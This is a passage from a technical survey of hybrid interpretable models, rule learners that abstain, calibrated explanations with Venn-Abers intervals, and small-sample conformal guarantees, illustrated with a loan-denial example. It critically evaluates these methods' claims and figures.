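With rules, routing is automatic. The system checks the rules for one class, then the rules for the other, and sends anyone who matches neither to the black box. Wang and Lin also built a version with a linear score and two thresholds:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w^\top x\geq\theta_+\\ -1 & \text{if } w^\top x\leq\theta_-\\ f_b(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

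Here $f_b$ is the black box, and a penalty on the gap $\theta_+-\theta_-$ replaces the transparency term. Only one threshold affects the hybrid's decision on each training record. If the black box would approve an applicant, the hybrid denies the loan only when the score is at or below $\theta_-$. If the black box would deny the applicant, the hybrid approves the loan only when the score is at or above $\theta_+$. Training is therefore an ordinary convex problem. On census data, it took about one minute, compared with eleven for the rules.

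On census data covering 48,842 people, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, accuracy hardly fell until transparency passed 50%. One hybrid used two rules to decide 71.6% of cases and was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for its black box alone. On a survey of 4,023 young people about exposure to violence, two rules that predict delinquency decided 80% of cases with no loss of accuracy. But on data about shopping coupons and police stops, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose. On the 2,017 coupon records, the best black box was 77.4% accurate, and no fully interpretable model did better than 67.8%. How much transparency a lender can get without losing much accuracy therefore depends on how many of its cases simple rules can predict well.

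### Controlling transparency

In these early methods, the user chooses how much weight to give transparency but can't be sure how much transparency will result. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, reran Wang's method with different random seeds and found that the same settings could give quite different transparency. On census data, transparency jumped from 0 to 0.5 around one particular weight. With a later method, Companion Rule List, a user who wanted transparency of at least 0.5 on the COMPAS data had to accept about 0.75 in half of the runs.

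Ferry and colleagues let the user require a minimum transparency instead. Their algorithm, HybridCORELS, searches ordered lists of rules and can prove that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a better objective value on the training data. One version trains the black box first, so the rules can correct its mistakes. The other finds the rules first, then trains the black box with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover.

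Both versions were tested on COMPAS (6,150 records), the census data and a larger employment dataset (203,358 records). On the two larger datasets, the rules could decide about 70% of cases while the hybrid stayed as accurate as the black box alone. On COMPAS, the rules-first version did better than the black box alone at intermediate levels of transparency. In one example, three rules about age and prior crimes decided 42.7% of cases, a random forest decided the rest, and the hybrid was 68.1% accurate.

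Their theory suggests that such a "sweet spot" should exist. Let $C$ be the transparency, $M$ the number of training records, and $|\mathcal{H}_s|$ and $|\mathcal{H}_c|$ the numbers of possible simple and complex models. If the right division of cases is known and some hybrid makes no errors at all, the probability that the trained hybrid has an error rate above $\epsilon$ is at most

$$|\mathcal{H}_s|\left(1-C(1-e^{-\epsilon})\right)^M+|\mathcal{H}_c|\left(1-(1-C)(1-e^{-\epsilon})\right)^M,$$

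leaving out two terms that can only lower the bound. The first term shrinks as transparency rises and the simple part gets more of the records, while the second grows because the black box gets fewer. The bound is therefore tightest somewhere in between.

Ferry and colleagues warn that the bound is loose and that its sweet spot won't match the one in real data. The bound is also uninformative for small tables. In their illustration, the simple models are decision trees three levels deep on 200 yes-or-no features, which gives about $3\times10^{18}$ possible trees. With 500 records and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is far above 1 at every level of transparency. The assumption of a perfect hybrid also fails for loans, since applicants with identical records can have different outcomes. The evidence for a sweet spot therefore comes mostly from the COMPAS result.

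*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) extends hybrids to decision trees that defer some inputs to a black box. One of its three algorithms converts an ordinary tree after training. The paper also proves a limit on how much a more sophisticated algorithm can improve on this conversion if the black box is about equally accurate on all inputs.

### A simple model that measures its own ignorance

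A rule in these hybrids gives the same answer to everyone who matches it, including people who only just match. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) presents FERL, a method that computes an uncertainty for each case from the rules themselves. FERL has no black box and abstains on doubtful cases, which a hybrid could instead pass to its black box.

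FERL grows a fuzzy decision tree, in which an input in a zone around a cutoff goes partly down both branches. It sets the width of this zone by finding the best cutoff on many resamples of the data and measuring how much these cutoffs vary. The zone should therefore be wide when there is too little data to estimate the cutoff precisely.

Let $\phi_o$ be the degree to which an input reaches leaf $o$, and $p_o(c)$ the share of that leaf's training records in class $c$. Each leaf assigns $\phi_o p_o(c)$ to class $c$ and leaves $1-\phi_o$ unassigned. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine independent pieces of evidence, then gives

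$$\tilde m(\text{unassigned})=\prod_o(1-\phi_o),\qquad \tilde m(c)=\prod_o\left(1-\phi_o+\phi_o p_o(c)\right)-\prod_o(1-\phi_o).$$

Dividing these values by their sum makes them add up to 1. The share not assigned to any class is the ignorance. The belief in a class is that class's share, and its plausibility is that share plus the ignorance. FERL keeps every class whose plausibility is at least as high as the highest belief, and abstains if it keeps all the classes.

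Take a tree with two leaves, one in which 90% of past borrowers repaid and one in which 20% did. Here are two applicants, one on the first leaf's side of the cutoff and one exactly on it:

| Reaches leaf 1 / leaf 2 | Belief: repays | Belief: defaults | Ignorance | Plausibility: defaults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.36 | repays |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.61 | abstain |

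Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested FERL on 30 tabular datasets, 17 of which have fewer than 1,000 records. The largest version averaged 143 rules. The last column of the table below is the failure rate among answered cases, averaged over all answer rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| FERL, largest version | 83.2% | 9.2% |
| Logistic regression | 81.1% | 10.6% |
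| CART decision tree | 79.8% | 19.9% |
| Random forest (black box) | 86.6% | 6.3% |

FERL beat every other rule learner in the study, but its lead over logistic regression was not statistically significant. On the 17 small tables, that lead averaged only 0.7 points of accuracy, and logistic regression was more accurate on seven of them. A version of FERL with about six rules, which a person could read in full, was 77.8% accurate.

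FERL's ignorance score is good at detecting inputs outside the range of the training data, which random forests can miss. A leaf's influence fades once a feature leaves that range. On seven datasets, an out-of-range input had a higher ignorance score than an ordinary one about 99% of the time, compared with 23% without this fading.

FERL's ignorance measure doesn't depend on how many records a leaf contains. If a leaf holds three past borrowers who all repaid, a new applicant who falls fully inside it gets a belief of 1 in repayment and an ignorance of 0, just as with 300 borrowers. The measure also depends heavily on how the evidence is combined. Dempster's rule assumes independent evidence, and the nodes of a tree are far from independent. When FERL combined every node rather than only the leaves, average ignorance fell from 23% to 0.07%. Even with leaves only, FERL's expected calibration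 error was about 16 percentage points, so a lender shouldn't read its confidence as a probability.

### Explaining a refusal

If the simple part declines a case, the applicant could at least learn why. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, do this for linear models with two thresholds, $t_-$ and $t_+$, that refuse any case scoring in between. They set the thresholds by Chow's trade-off between errors and refusals. The explanation of a refusal is the smallest set of features $E$ that guarantees it whatever values the other features take:

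$$s_{\min}(E)\geq t_-\quad\text{and}\quad s_{\max}(E)\leq t_+,$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores possible when only the features in $E$ are fixed.

Suppose a lender's score is 4 × utilization + 0.5 × inquiries + 0.4 × delinquency − 2.3, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, and it refuses to decide between −1 and 1. For an applicant with a utilization of 0.5, the other two features can only move the score between −0.3 and 0.6. Utilization alone therefore explains the refusal, and no change in inquiries or delinquency would have led to a decision. Finding the smallest set can be hard in principle, but on the ten datasets they tried it took between 1 and 170 milliseconds on average. Here are five of them:

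| Dataset | Test records | Refused | Accuracy if forced to answer | Accuracy on answered cases | Features needed to explain a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 231 | 1.3% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 8.0 of 8 |
| Heart disease | 90 | 42.2% | 85.6% | 96.2% | 6.8 of 13 |
| Breast cancer | 171 | 19.9% | 93.6% | 98.5% | 2.0 of 30 |
| Sonar | 63 | 71.4% | 68.3% | 94.4% | 39.3 of 60 |
| Spambase | 1,381 | 68.2% | 62.3% | 95.0% | 44.0 of 57 |

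The accuracy gains are probably exaggerated. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez got 92.8% on Spambase from logistic regression without refusing anything, so the model here seems to have been a poor fit to begin with. The 94.4% on Sonar is 17 correct answers out of 18. The explanations are useful for breast cancer, where two features are enough. On Pima, explaining a refusal takes all eight features, which is no help to the patient. The explanations get this long because the guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of the remaining features, including ones that never occur. The Anchors method gave much shorter explanations on most of the datasets, but without the guarantee.

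Fernandes and Rocha suggest, as future work, using such a model as a surrogate, so that its refusals would mark where it can't be relied on to explain the black box. The loan example gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Their model refuses when a score is close to the cutoff, but a surrogate can misrepresent the black box at any score. The LIME surrogate scores the applicant with all four factors at about 8.9, far above the cutoff of 4 assumed earlier, so it would not refuse, and the notice would still give the wrong main reason. Fernandes and Rocha also mention designing the refusal region around the places where the surrogate fails to imitate the black box. That could work better, but it first requires a way to measure those failures, such as disagreement on fresh inputs.

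### What a hybrid still has to get right

When the simple part decides a case, fidelity is no longer in question, but the stated reason may still not be the one the applicant needs. As with anchors, the loan applicant may match one rule about delinquency and inquiries and another about history and utilization, and the notice may report only the first. This is easier to fix than with a surrogate, because the lender can check every rule and report all that apply.

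The more serious objection is that, although the explanation is no longer in doubt, the routing is. The simple part must be shown to be good enough on the cases it takes, and a search over many rules will favor ones that happened to do well on the training data. Ferry and colleagues allowed rules that cover as little as 1% of the records, which is more than 1,000 people in their employment data but would be only five in a table of 500. A rule that is wrong 20% of the time gets all five records right about one time in three, so a search through 300 candidates could find many such rules that make no errors on the training data.

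It is easier to estimate where a simple model is reliable than to estimate the quality of a local explanation. A rule that covers 200 past applicants can be tested on 200 real outcomes, whereas a local surrogate depends on artificial inputs or a few real neighbors. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) also trains a separate gate to predict, from the features alone, where the simple model's output will be acceptable. The method guarantees a limit on the share of routed cases in which quality drops too far. That limit applies to routed cases as a group, and setting a threshold from a few hundred records brings other problems. Still, a lender with a few broad rules and some held-out records can check the routing fairly directly.

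Hybrids give no explanation for the hard cases, and the people affected may not be a random selection. In Wang and Lin's two-rule census model, both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. If a lender's rules covered only approvals, transparency could be 70% even though no rejected applicant would get a reason. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) treats this as a question of fairness and examines four hybrid methods, including Wang's and both versions of HybridCORELS.

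Wang and Lin propose applying an ordinary explainer to whatever the black box decides, but this brings back the original problem in the cases where a surrogate is most likely to fail. Ferry and colleagues suggest that experts could review those decisions, and higher transparency would leave them fewer to check. A lender could also let the black box approve applicants by itself, since the duty to give specific reasons applies to denials, and send any application it would deny to a loan officer. This would be slower and more expensive, but every denial would come from a readable rule or from a person who can explain it.

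Finally, the simple part can make wrong predictions with high confidence. One of Wang's hybrids, trained on heart-disease data, predicts disease for anyone under 35 whose maximum heart rate is at least 178. A heart rate that high is normal during hard exercise at that age, so the rule may reflect a quirk of the few young patients in the data. A patient who matches it gets a perfectly faithful explanation of a doubtful diagnosis, and the case never goes to the black box. A hybrid's advantage is that a cardiologist can read the rule, question it and delete it, after which those patients go to the black box unless another rule covers them. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, quote the saying that "understandable models have understandable flaws". This holds when an attentive expert reviews two or three rules, but it is much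 less convincing for FERL's 143 rules.

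## Showing or repairing uncertain explanations instead of withholding them

A hybrid gives no explanation for the cases its simple part doesn't decide, and withholding explanations based on any score also leaves some people without one. Some researchers would rather give everyone an explanation. One option is to show each explanation with its uncertainty and let the reader judge. Another is to use the uncertainty to find the poor explanations and improve them with more computation.

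### Two fitted curves for one applicant

Calibrated Explanations, a method for showing uncertainty, starts from the prediction. It replaces the black box's score with a pair of probabilities from a Venn-Abers predictor, which Vovk and Petej introduced in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2014). The version it uses comes from Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*:

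1. Hold out some records with known outcomes as a calibration set, and train the black box on the rest.
2. Score the calibration records and the new case with the black box, and sort them by score.
3. Assume that the new case is negative. Fit the curve that best matches the outcomes without ever falling as the score rises, and read off its height at the new case. This is the lower probability, $p_0$.
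4. Assume that the new case is positive and fit the curve again. Its height at the new case is the upper probability, $p_1$.

The curve is easy to fit by hand. Wherever a group of records has a higher average outcome than the next group up, merge the two groups and give them their joint average. Suppose a lender has eight calibration records, four of which defaulted (outcome 1), and a new applicant's score falls in the middle:

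| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | New | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Curve if the new applicant repays | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | **1/3** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Curve if the new applicant defaults | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | **2/3** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The applicant's interval runs from 1/3 to 2/3. It is wide because one more record makes a large difference among eight.

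When a lender needs a single number, the usual formula is

$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1},$$

which gives $(2/3)/(4/3)=0.5$ here. It picks the probability whose extra logarithmic loss, compared with using $p_0$ or $p_1$ as appropriate, is the same whether the applicant repays or defaults. The result is a weighted average of the interval's midpoint and 0.5, in which 0.5 gets more weight as the interval gets wider. An interval from 0 to 0.2 becomes 0.17 instead of 0.10.

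### What the guarantee covers

Vovk and Petej prove that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated if all the records are independent draws from the same distribution. For example, of the cases where that probability is 0.3, 30% are positive on average. The proof works because each height of the curve is the average outcome of the records at that height, and when the new applicant is included with their true outcome, they are equally likely to be any of those records.

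The calibrated probability is the one computed by assuming the outcome that actually occurs. It is 2/3 if the applicant defaults and 1/3 if the applicant repays. The lender learns which one only after the outcome, when it no longer needs a prediction. But it can use a weaker result that follows from the theorem, namely that the overall default rate lies between the expected lower probability and the expected upper one.

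Two later papers go further. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) states that "the interval must contain the true probability", and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) makes the same claim. This is false if the true probability means the individual applicant's chance of default. Suppose a black box gives everyone the same score, and 30 of the 99 calibration records are defaults. Every new applicant then gets an interval from 0.30 to 0.31, whether their real chance of default is 5% or 60%. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns averages over everyone with the same prediction.

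The merged estimate has no such guarantee, although Vovk and colleagues found that merged estimates did better in practice than two standard calibration methods.

The interval's width depends only on where the applicant's score falls among the calibration scores, so someone with a very unusual record but a common score gets a narrow interval. The interval therefore can't replace the measures of missing training data that Zhu and colleagues use. Vovk and Petej's original version is better in this respect because it retrains the black box twice for each new case, once with each assumed outcome. Its interval widens if a single record can change the black box's score a lot. Retraining takes a lot of computation for large models but may be practical on a table of a few hundred records.

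### From probabilities to feature weights

*Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) turns these intervals into an explanation by changing one feature at a time and recalculating the calibrated probability. Each weight is the difference between two outputs of the calibrated black box. The method uses no linear surrogate, so a poor linear fit to a nonlinear model can't distort the weights.

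For a categorical feature, the method tries every other value. For a numerical feature, it finds a threshold close to the person's value and tries three typical values from the other side of it, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the calibration records there. If $\bar p_f$ is the average calibrated probability after changing feature $f$, and $\bar p_{0,f}$ and $\bar p_{1,f}$ are the average lower and upper probabilities, then

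$$w_f=p-\bar p_f,\qquad \text{with an interval from } p-\bar p_{1,f}\ \text{ to }\ p-\bar p_{0,f}.$$

Suppose correcting the delinquency changes the earlier applicant's interval to 0.20–0.40, with a merged estimate of 0.33. Delinquency then gets a weight of $0.50-0.33=0.17$, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.30.

In an example from the Pima diabetes data, a patient has a calibrated probability of diabetes of about 0.6. Glucose adds 0.11 as long as it stays above 106.5, while age and number of pregnancies each lower the probability by about 0.07. The interval for blood pressure includes zero, so a doctor can't tell whether it matters for this patient.

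The method would probably give the applicant in the original loan example the right main reasons, because correcting the credit history or the utilization lowers the black box's log-odds the most. Calibration doesn't reverse this order, but it can produce ties. A Venn-Abers predictor uses only the order of the scores, so two corrections get the same weight if no calibration record has a score between those of the two corrected versions of the applicant. This will happen often when there are few calibration records.

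Changing one feature at a time also has the weakness that Shanklin and colleagues described. If either a short history or high utilization were enough to trigger the penalty, both would get a weight of zero. The software can measure the effect of changing several features together, which would reveal the problem if someone tried the right pair.

The intervals leave out some uncertainty. The formula treats the applicant's probability $p$ as exact, although its interval runs from 0.33 to 0.67. If both probabilities can be anywhere in their intervals, the effect of delinquency could be anything from −0.07 to 0.47, so even its direction is uncertain.

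The calibration guarantee may also not apply to the altered records, because it requires a case to come from the same population as the calibration set. A record with one value swapped may have a combination of values that no real person has. Decker and colleagues found that black-box models often give unreliable probabilities on inputs of this kind. Löfström and colleagues list perturbations outside the natural range of the data as a problem for future work.

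### How the weights held up in tests

Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 public datasets with between 104 and 1,343 records, all but two of them below 1,000. They explained 20 test cases from each dataset and repeated every explanation 30 times, with a new random seed each time. The variance in the weight of the most influential feature was below $10^{-31}$ on every dataset. The method is more stable than LIME, but this follows from its design, since it draws no random perturbations.

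In a more informative test, Löfström and colleagues drew new training and calibration sets each time and retrained the black box. The variance of the top weight averaged 0.015 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.012 for random forests, compared with 0.016 for the black box's own probabilities. They conclude that the method is fairly robust.

That comparison is too generous, because a weight is usually much smaller than a probability. A variance of 0.015 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.12. On the diabetes data, the standard deviation was 0.12 or 0.13, depending on the model, while the largest weight in the example patient's explanation was 0.11. If the example is typical, training on a different sample of patients could make the largest weight disappear or change sign.

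Neither test shows whether the intervals are accurate. Slack and colleagues counted how often BayesLIME's intervals contained the coefficients estimated from a much larger sample. A similar check here would count how often a weight's interval contains the weight estimated from new training and calibration sets. The intervals come from one trained model and one calibration set, so there is little reason to expect them to cover the variation that the retraining test found.

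### A faster version and "ensured" explanations

Fast Calibrated Explanations does all the perturbing in advance. For each feature, it shuffles that feature's values in the calibration set or adds noise to them, then builds a separate Venn-Abers predictor from the result. A feature's weight is the difference between the person's ordinary calibrated probability and the one from that feature's predictor. On the same 25 datasets, the average time per explanation fell from 0.220 seconds to 0.002. The faster version lacks the conditions under which a weight applies, the alternative scenarios and the option of changing several features together.

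It has a more serious drawback for denial notices. As written, the algorithm never alters the applicant's own record and uses that record only to get the black box's score. Two applicants with the same score therefore get the same weights, even if one has a delinquency and the other has a long list of inquiries. This may be acceptable for monitoring a model in real time, but not for telling people why a lender rejected them. A lender with a small table also has little need for the extra speed.

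*Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) instead uses the intervals to produce "ensured" explanations, which identify changes to a person's features that would make the prediction less uncertain. For the applicant with an interval of 0.33–0.67, such an explanation might be that the interval would narrow to 0.20–0.25 if utilization were below 30%. Because there can be many such explanations, the paper also proposes a ranking that balances low uncertainty against high probability.

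An ensured explanation could help a loan officer see which entry in the record puts an applicant in a range where the lender has little data. It is less useful to the applicant, because the narrower interval applies to a hypothetical person with lower utilization, and the lender learns nothing new about the real applicant.

### Reject policies in the software

The Calibrated Explanations software also allows withholding. Calibrated Explanations' *Reject Policy Guide* describes four policies:

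| Policy | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| NONE (the default) | Every explanation, with no check |
| FLAG | Every explanation, with the doubtful cases marked |
| ONLY_ACCEPTED | Explanations for the confident cases only |
| ONLY_REJECTED | Explanations for the doubtful cases only |

ONLY_ACCEPTED is what most supporters of withholding have in mind. ONLY_REJECTED does the reverse, and the guide suggests using it to build a queue of cases for human review. This is reasonable because a reviewer who must confirm or overrule a doubtful prediction probably needs the explanation more than anyone else.

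The trigger is a conformal prediction set, which contains the outcomes that the software can't rule out at a chosen confidence level (95% by default). The software accepts a case if the set contains exactly one outcome. It rejects the case as "ambiguous" if the set contains several and as a "novelty" if the set is empty.

For a loan, an outcome's strangeness can be defined as one minus its calibrated probability. The software computes the strangeness of the true outcome for each calibration record and uses these values to choose a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.70, an outcome stays in the set when its probability is at least 0.30. An applicant with a 0.85 chance of default keeps only one outcome and passes. An applicant with a 0.50 chance keeps both, so the software rejects the case as ambiguous. If the black box were more accurate, the cutoff might be 0.40, which would require a probability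 of at least 0.60. The applicant at 0.50 would then keep neither outcome and count as a novelty.

With two outcomes and the default score, both kinds of rejection therefore mean only that the calibrated probability is too close to 0.5, so a "novelty" need not be an unusual applicant. A higher confidence level also doesn't always lead to more rejections, contrary to the guide's advice. Raising the confidence level raises the cutoff, and an increase from 0.40 to 0.50 would reduce rejections by leaving fewer sets empty.

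This makes rejection by the default score a close relative of Chow's rule. It detects doubtful predictions, whereas a confident prediction can still have feature weights with wide intervals. An optional score, also called "ensured", mixes in the width of the prediction's interval:

$$\text{score}=(1-w)\times\text{interval width}+w\times\text{default score},$$

where the user chooses $w$. This brings in some uncertainty about the probability itself, but still none about the weights. A user who wants to withhold explanations with uncertain weights has to write that rule separately.

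### Repairing the explanations that need it

In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) use an uncertainty score to decide which explanations to improve. They start with an amortized explainer, a neural network trained to predict SHAP values directly from the input, which is very fast but sometimes wrong. A sampling method such as KernelSHAP can be more accurate, but it must query the black box many times for each case.

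Two proposed methods detect mistakes by the network that produces the fast explanations. "Deep uncertainty" trains this network 20 times with different random seeds and measures how much the explanations vary. "Learned uncertainty" trains a second network to predict the squared gap between the fast explanation and one computed by sampling. The user decides what share of cases should keep the fast explanation, and a calibration set determines the matching uncertainty threshold.

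Cases above the threshold get a blend of the two explanations, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues call an explanation with initial guess:

$$\text{repaired}=\lambda\times\text{fast}+(1-\lambda)\times\text{sampled}.$$

For each band of uncertainty, they choose the $\lambda$ that brings the blend closest to another sampled explanation on the calibration set. If the errors of the two explanations are uncorrelated, with average squared errors of $A$ for the fast one and $M$ for the sampled one, the best choice is $\lambda=M/(A+M)$, and the blend's error is $AM/(A+M)$. With $A=0.04$ and $M=0.02$, the blend gives the fast explanation a third of the weight and has an error of 0.013, lower than either explanation alone.

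Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 records from each of two tabular datasets. The Adult income dataset has 12 features, and the other, which records how often people shared news articles, has 58. They measured error against SHAP values from KernelSHAP, run until it converged.

| Dataset | Average error of the fast explainer | Error in the half with the lowest uncertainty | Implied error in the other half |
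|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |

On the income data, the flagged half had about eight times the error of the other half, so the score would also work well for withholding explanations. On the news data, the flagged half had only about 1.6 times the error.

The news data also shows why blending is safer than replacing. The sampled explanations used only 32 queries, too few to determine 58 coefficients, and had higher error than the fast explainer's. Replacing flagged explanations with them made the average worse, but blending the two still improved it. Repairing only the most uncertain 20% of cases improved the worst explanations on both tables.

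Some explanations had large squared errors but still ranked the features in nearly the right order, and the order is what matters for a denial notice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the second network could learn to predict ranking errors instead.

If a sampled explanation takes $n$ queries and a share $\alpha$ of cases keeps the fast explanation, the average is $1+(1-\alpha)n$ queries per case. With $n = 32$ and 80% of cases keeping the fast explanation, that is 7.4. This average excludes training, which took 290,000 queries for the income data (145 for each of the 2,000 training explanations).

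Training a neural network to produce explanations makes sense for a slow model with many cases to explain, but much less for a small table. A lender with 500 records would have perhaps 250 for training the explainer, which is very few for a neural network. The lender also has little need for one, since exact SHAP values for 12 features take 4,096 queries per applicant, and a small random forest can answer those quickly. Using a quickly computed score to decide where to run more queries is still worthwhile. Mikriukov and colleagues' later method also starts with a quickly computed score, but it withholds the doubtful explanations instead of improving them.

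### What each alternative can and cannot fix

Zhu and colleagues would reject an explanation where the black box lacks data, but Löfström and colleagues would show it with wide intervals, which keeps information that an all-or-nothing rule discards. Suppose an explanation gives delinquency a weight between 0.10 and 0.30 and inquiries a weight between −0.05 and 0.08. A loan officer can take delinquency seriously and ignore inquiries, whereas a rule that judges the explanation as a whole might have withheld both weights.

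Showing uncertainty gives the reader more work. If three factors have overlapping intervals, somebody still has to decide which two go on the notice, and an applicant is poorly placed to do that. People may also ignore or misread the intervals. Showing uncertainty therefore seems better suited to loan officers and doctors, who can look up other information, than to the people they make decisions about.

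Showing an interval also risks false precision, which withholding the explanation avoids. A reader who sees "0.10 to 0.30" will probably assume that it covers every important source of error, but Calibrated Explanations' intervals leave out the effect of retraining, and BayesLIME's leave out the choice of neighborhood.

Repair avoids these problems when the error comes from too few queries. A lender can query its own black box as often as it likes, so in that case it has little reason to withhold an explanation or show a wide interval. But repair only brings an explanation closer to what the same method would give with unlimited queries. For the loan applicant, exact SHAP values still put delinquency and inquiries first, so even after a perfect repair, the notice would leave out the utilization error.

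More queries also can't make up for missing training records. If the black box was trained on few applicants like this one, a repaired explanation will describe its prediction more accurately, but the prediction will still be a guess. The choice is then between showing the uncertainty and withholding the explanation, and it depends mostly on whether the reader can use a wide interval. When the form of the explanation is wrong, as it is for the loan applicant, the lender should change the form, for example by reporting how each correction, or each pair of corrections, would affect the decision.

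## What a small calibration set can and cannot guarantee

A lender needs records to choose a cutoff for withholding explanations. Suppose it has 300 past applicants and uses 200 to train the black box, 50 to calibrate the cutoff and 50 to test it. If 30% of applicants defaulted, only about 15 of the calibration records are defaults. If 70% of explanations pass the cutoff, the lender would show 35 of the 50 in the test set. Three bad ones would give an observed failure rate of 9%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2% to 23%. The lender can't tell whether its rule works well or whether nearly one in four of the explanations it shows is bad. It could move records from training to calibration, but then the black box would have even less data.

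### How far interval coverage can drift

Split conformal prediction, used earlier to calculate a limit on the next gap from 99 measured ones, guarantees the target coverage on average over many calibration sets. A lender has only one calibration set, and the coverage of the intervals built from it may be well above or below the target.

The size of this drift follows from a short argument. Suppose the limit is the $k$th smallest of $n$ calibration gaps. Replace each gap with its rank in the whole population, meaning the share of all gaps that are smaller. If the gaps are independent and have no ties, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the black box and the surrogate are. The interval coverage $C$ is the rank of the limit, so it is at most $c$ exactly when at least $k$ of the $n$ ranks are at most $c$:

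$$P(C\leq c)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}c^i(1-c)^{n-i}.$$

This is the Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$ and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}.$$

For a 90% target, 50 records give $k=46$ and a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With 1,000 records, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

Low coverage is therefore fairly common with small sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) puts the chance of coverage below 85% at about 15% with 30 calibration records, and the chance of coverage below 80% at about 4%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration records, which typically keep coverage between 88% and 92%. The lender's whole table has less than a third as many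 records.

A small test set makes the drift hard to detect. As *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out, finite samples affect both calibration and testing. With 50 records for each, the lender's observed coverage has a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points. An observed coverage of 84% could result from an unlucky calibration set, an unlucky test set, or a problem with the procedure.

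### A guarantee for the calibration set at hand

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a different promise. They work on surrogates that replace slow engineering simulations, but the argument applies to any conformal limit. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, such as 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The method then uses the Beta distribution to find the smallest $k$ for which

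$$P(C\geq 0.90)\geq 0.95.$$

The lender still sorts the same gaps but picks a larger one as the limit. The table compares the two guarantees, and its last column assumes normally distributed errors.

| Calibration records | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85%, standard limit | Standard limit | Limit under the new promise | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.2 points | 15% | 28th smallest | 30th | about 35% |
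| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% | 46th | 49th | about 27% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 6% | 91st | 96th | about 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | almost 0 | 901st | 916th | about 5% |

With fewer than 29 records, even setting the limit at the largest gap does not provide this guarantee. With 29 or 30, the limit is the largest gap, so one unusual record can determine the width for everyone.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that the wider intervals may be less informative, and suggest relaxing the minimum coverage or the confidence where that is acceptable. For example, if the lender with 50 records accepts a minimum coverage of 85% instead of 90%, it can use the 47th smallest gap, only one place above the standard limit.

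The new guarantee is more useful to a lender because it covers the calibration set the lender actually has. But it adds no information, and the extra width comes from the small sample. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the same Beta distribution for yes-or-no outcomes and calibrates each outcome separately. The lender's 15 defaults would be far too few for that. Even if the lender set the limit at the largest of their 15 scores, it could be only 79% confident of covering 90% of future defaults.

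### No failures in 20 is weak evidence

A withholding threshold faces the same problem, because the lender has to judge it by counting failures among the explanations it shows. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $m$ shown explanations are all good is $(1-p)^m$. Failure rates that would make this result less likely than 5% are implausible, which leaves an upper limit of

$$p=1-0.05^{1/m}.$$

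If the lender shows 20 explanations and none fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the lender needs 59 shown explanations without a failure. A calibration set of 50 records is too small for this, even if the lender shows every explanation and none fail.

Each failure raises the number required. These are the numbers of shown explanations needed for 95% confidence:

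| Failures observed | True rate below 5% | True rate below 10% | True rate below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 | 14 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 | 22 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 | 30 |
| 3 | 153 | 76 | 37 |

A good rule will often fail such a test. Suppose only 5% of shown explanations are bad and the lender wants to certify a rate below 10%. With 46 shown, the rule passes only if at most one is bad, and the chance of that is about one in three.

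Tightening the threshold may lower the failure rate, but it also leaves fewer shown explanations for estimating that rate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a simple, cautious bound on the error of such an estimate. Under that bound, the lender would need 185 shown explanations to be 95% sure that its estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true rate.

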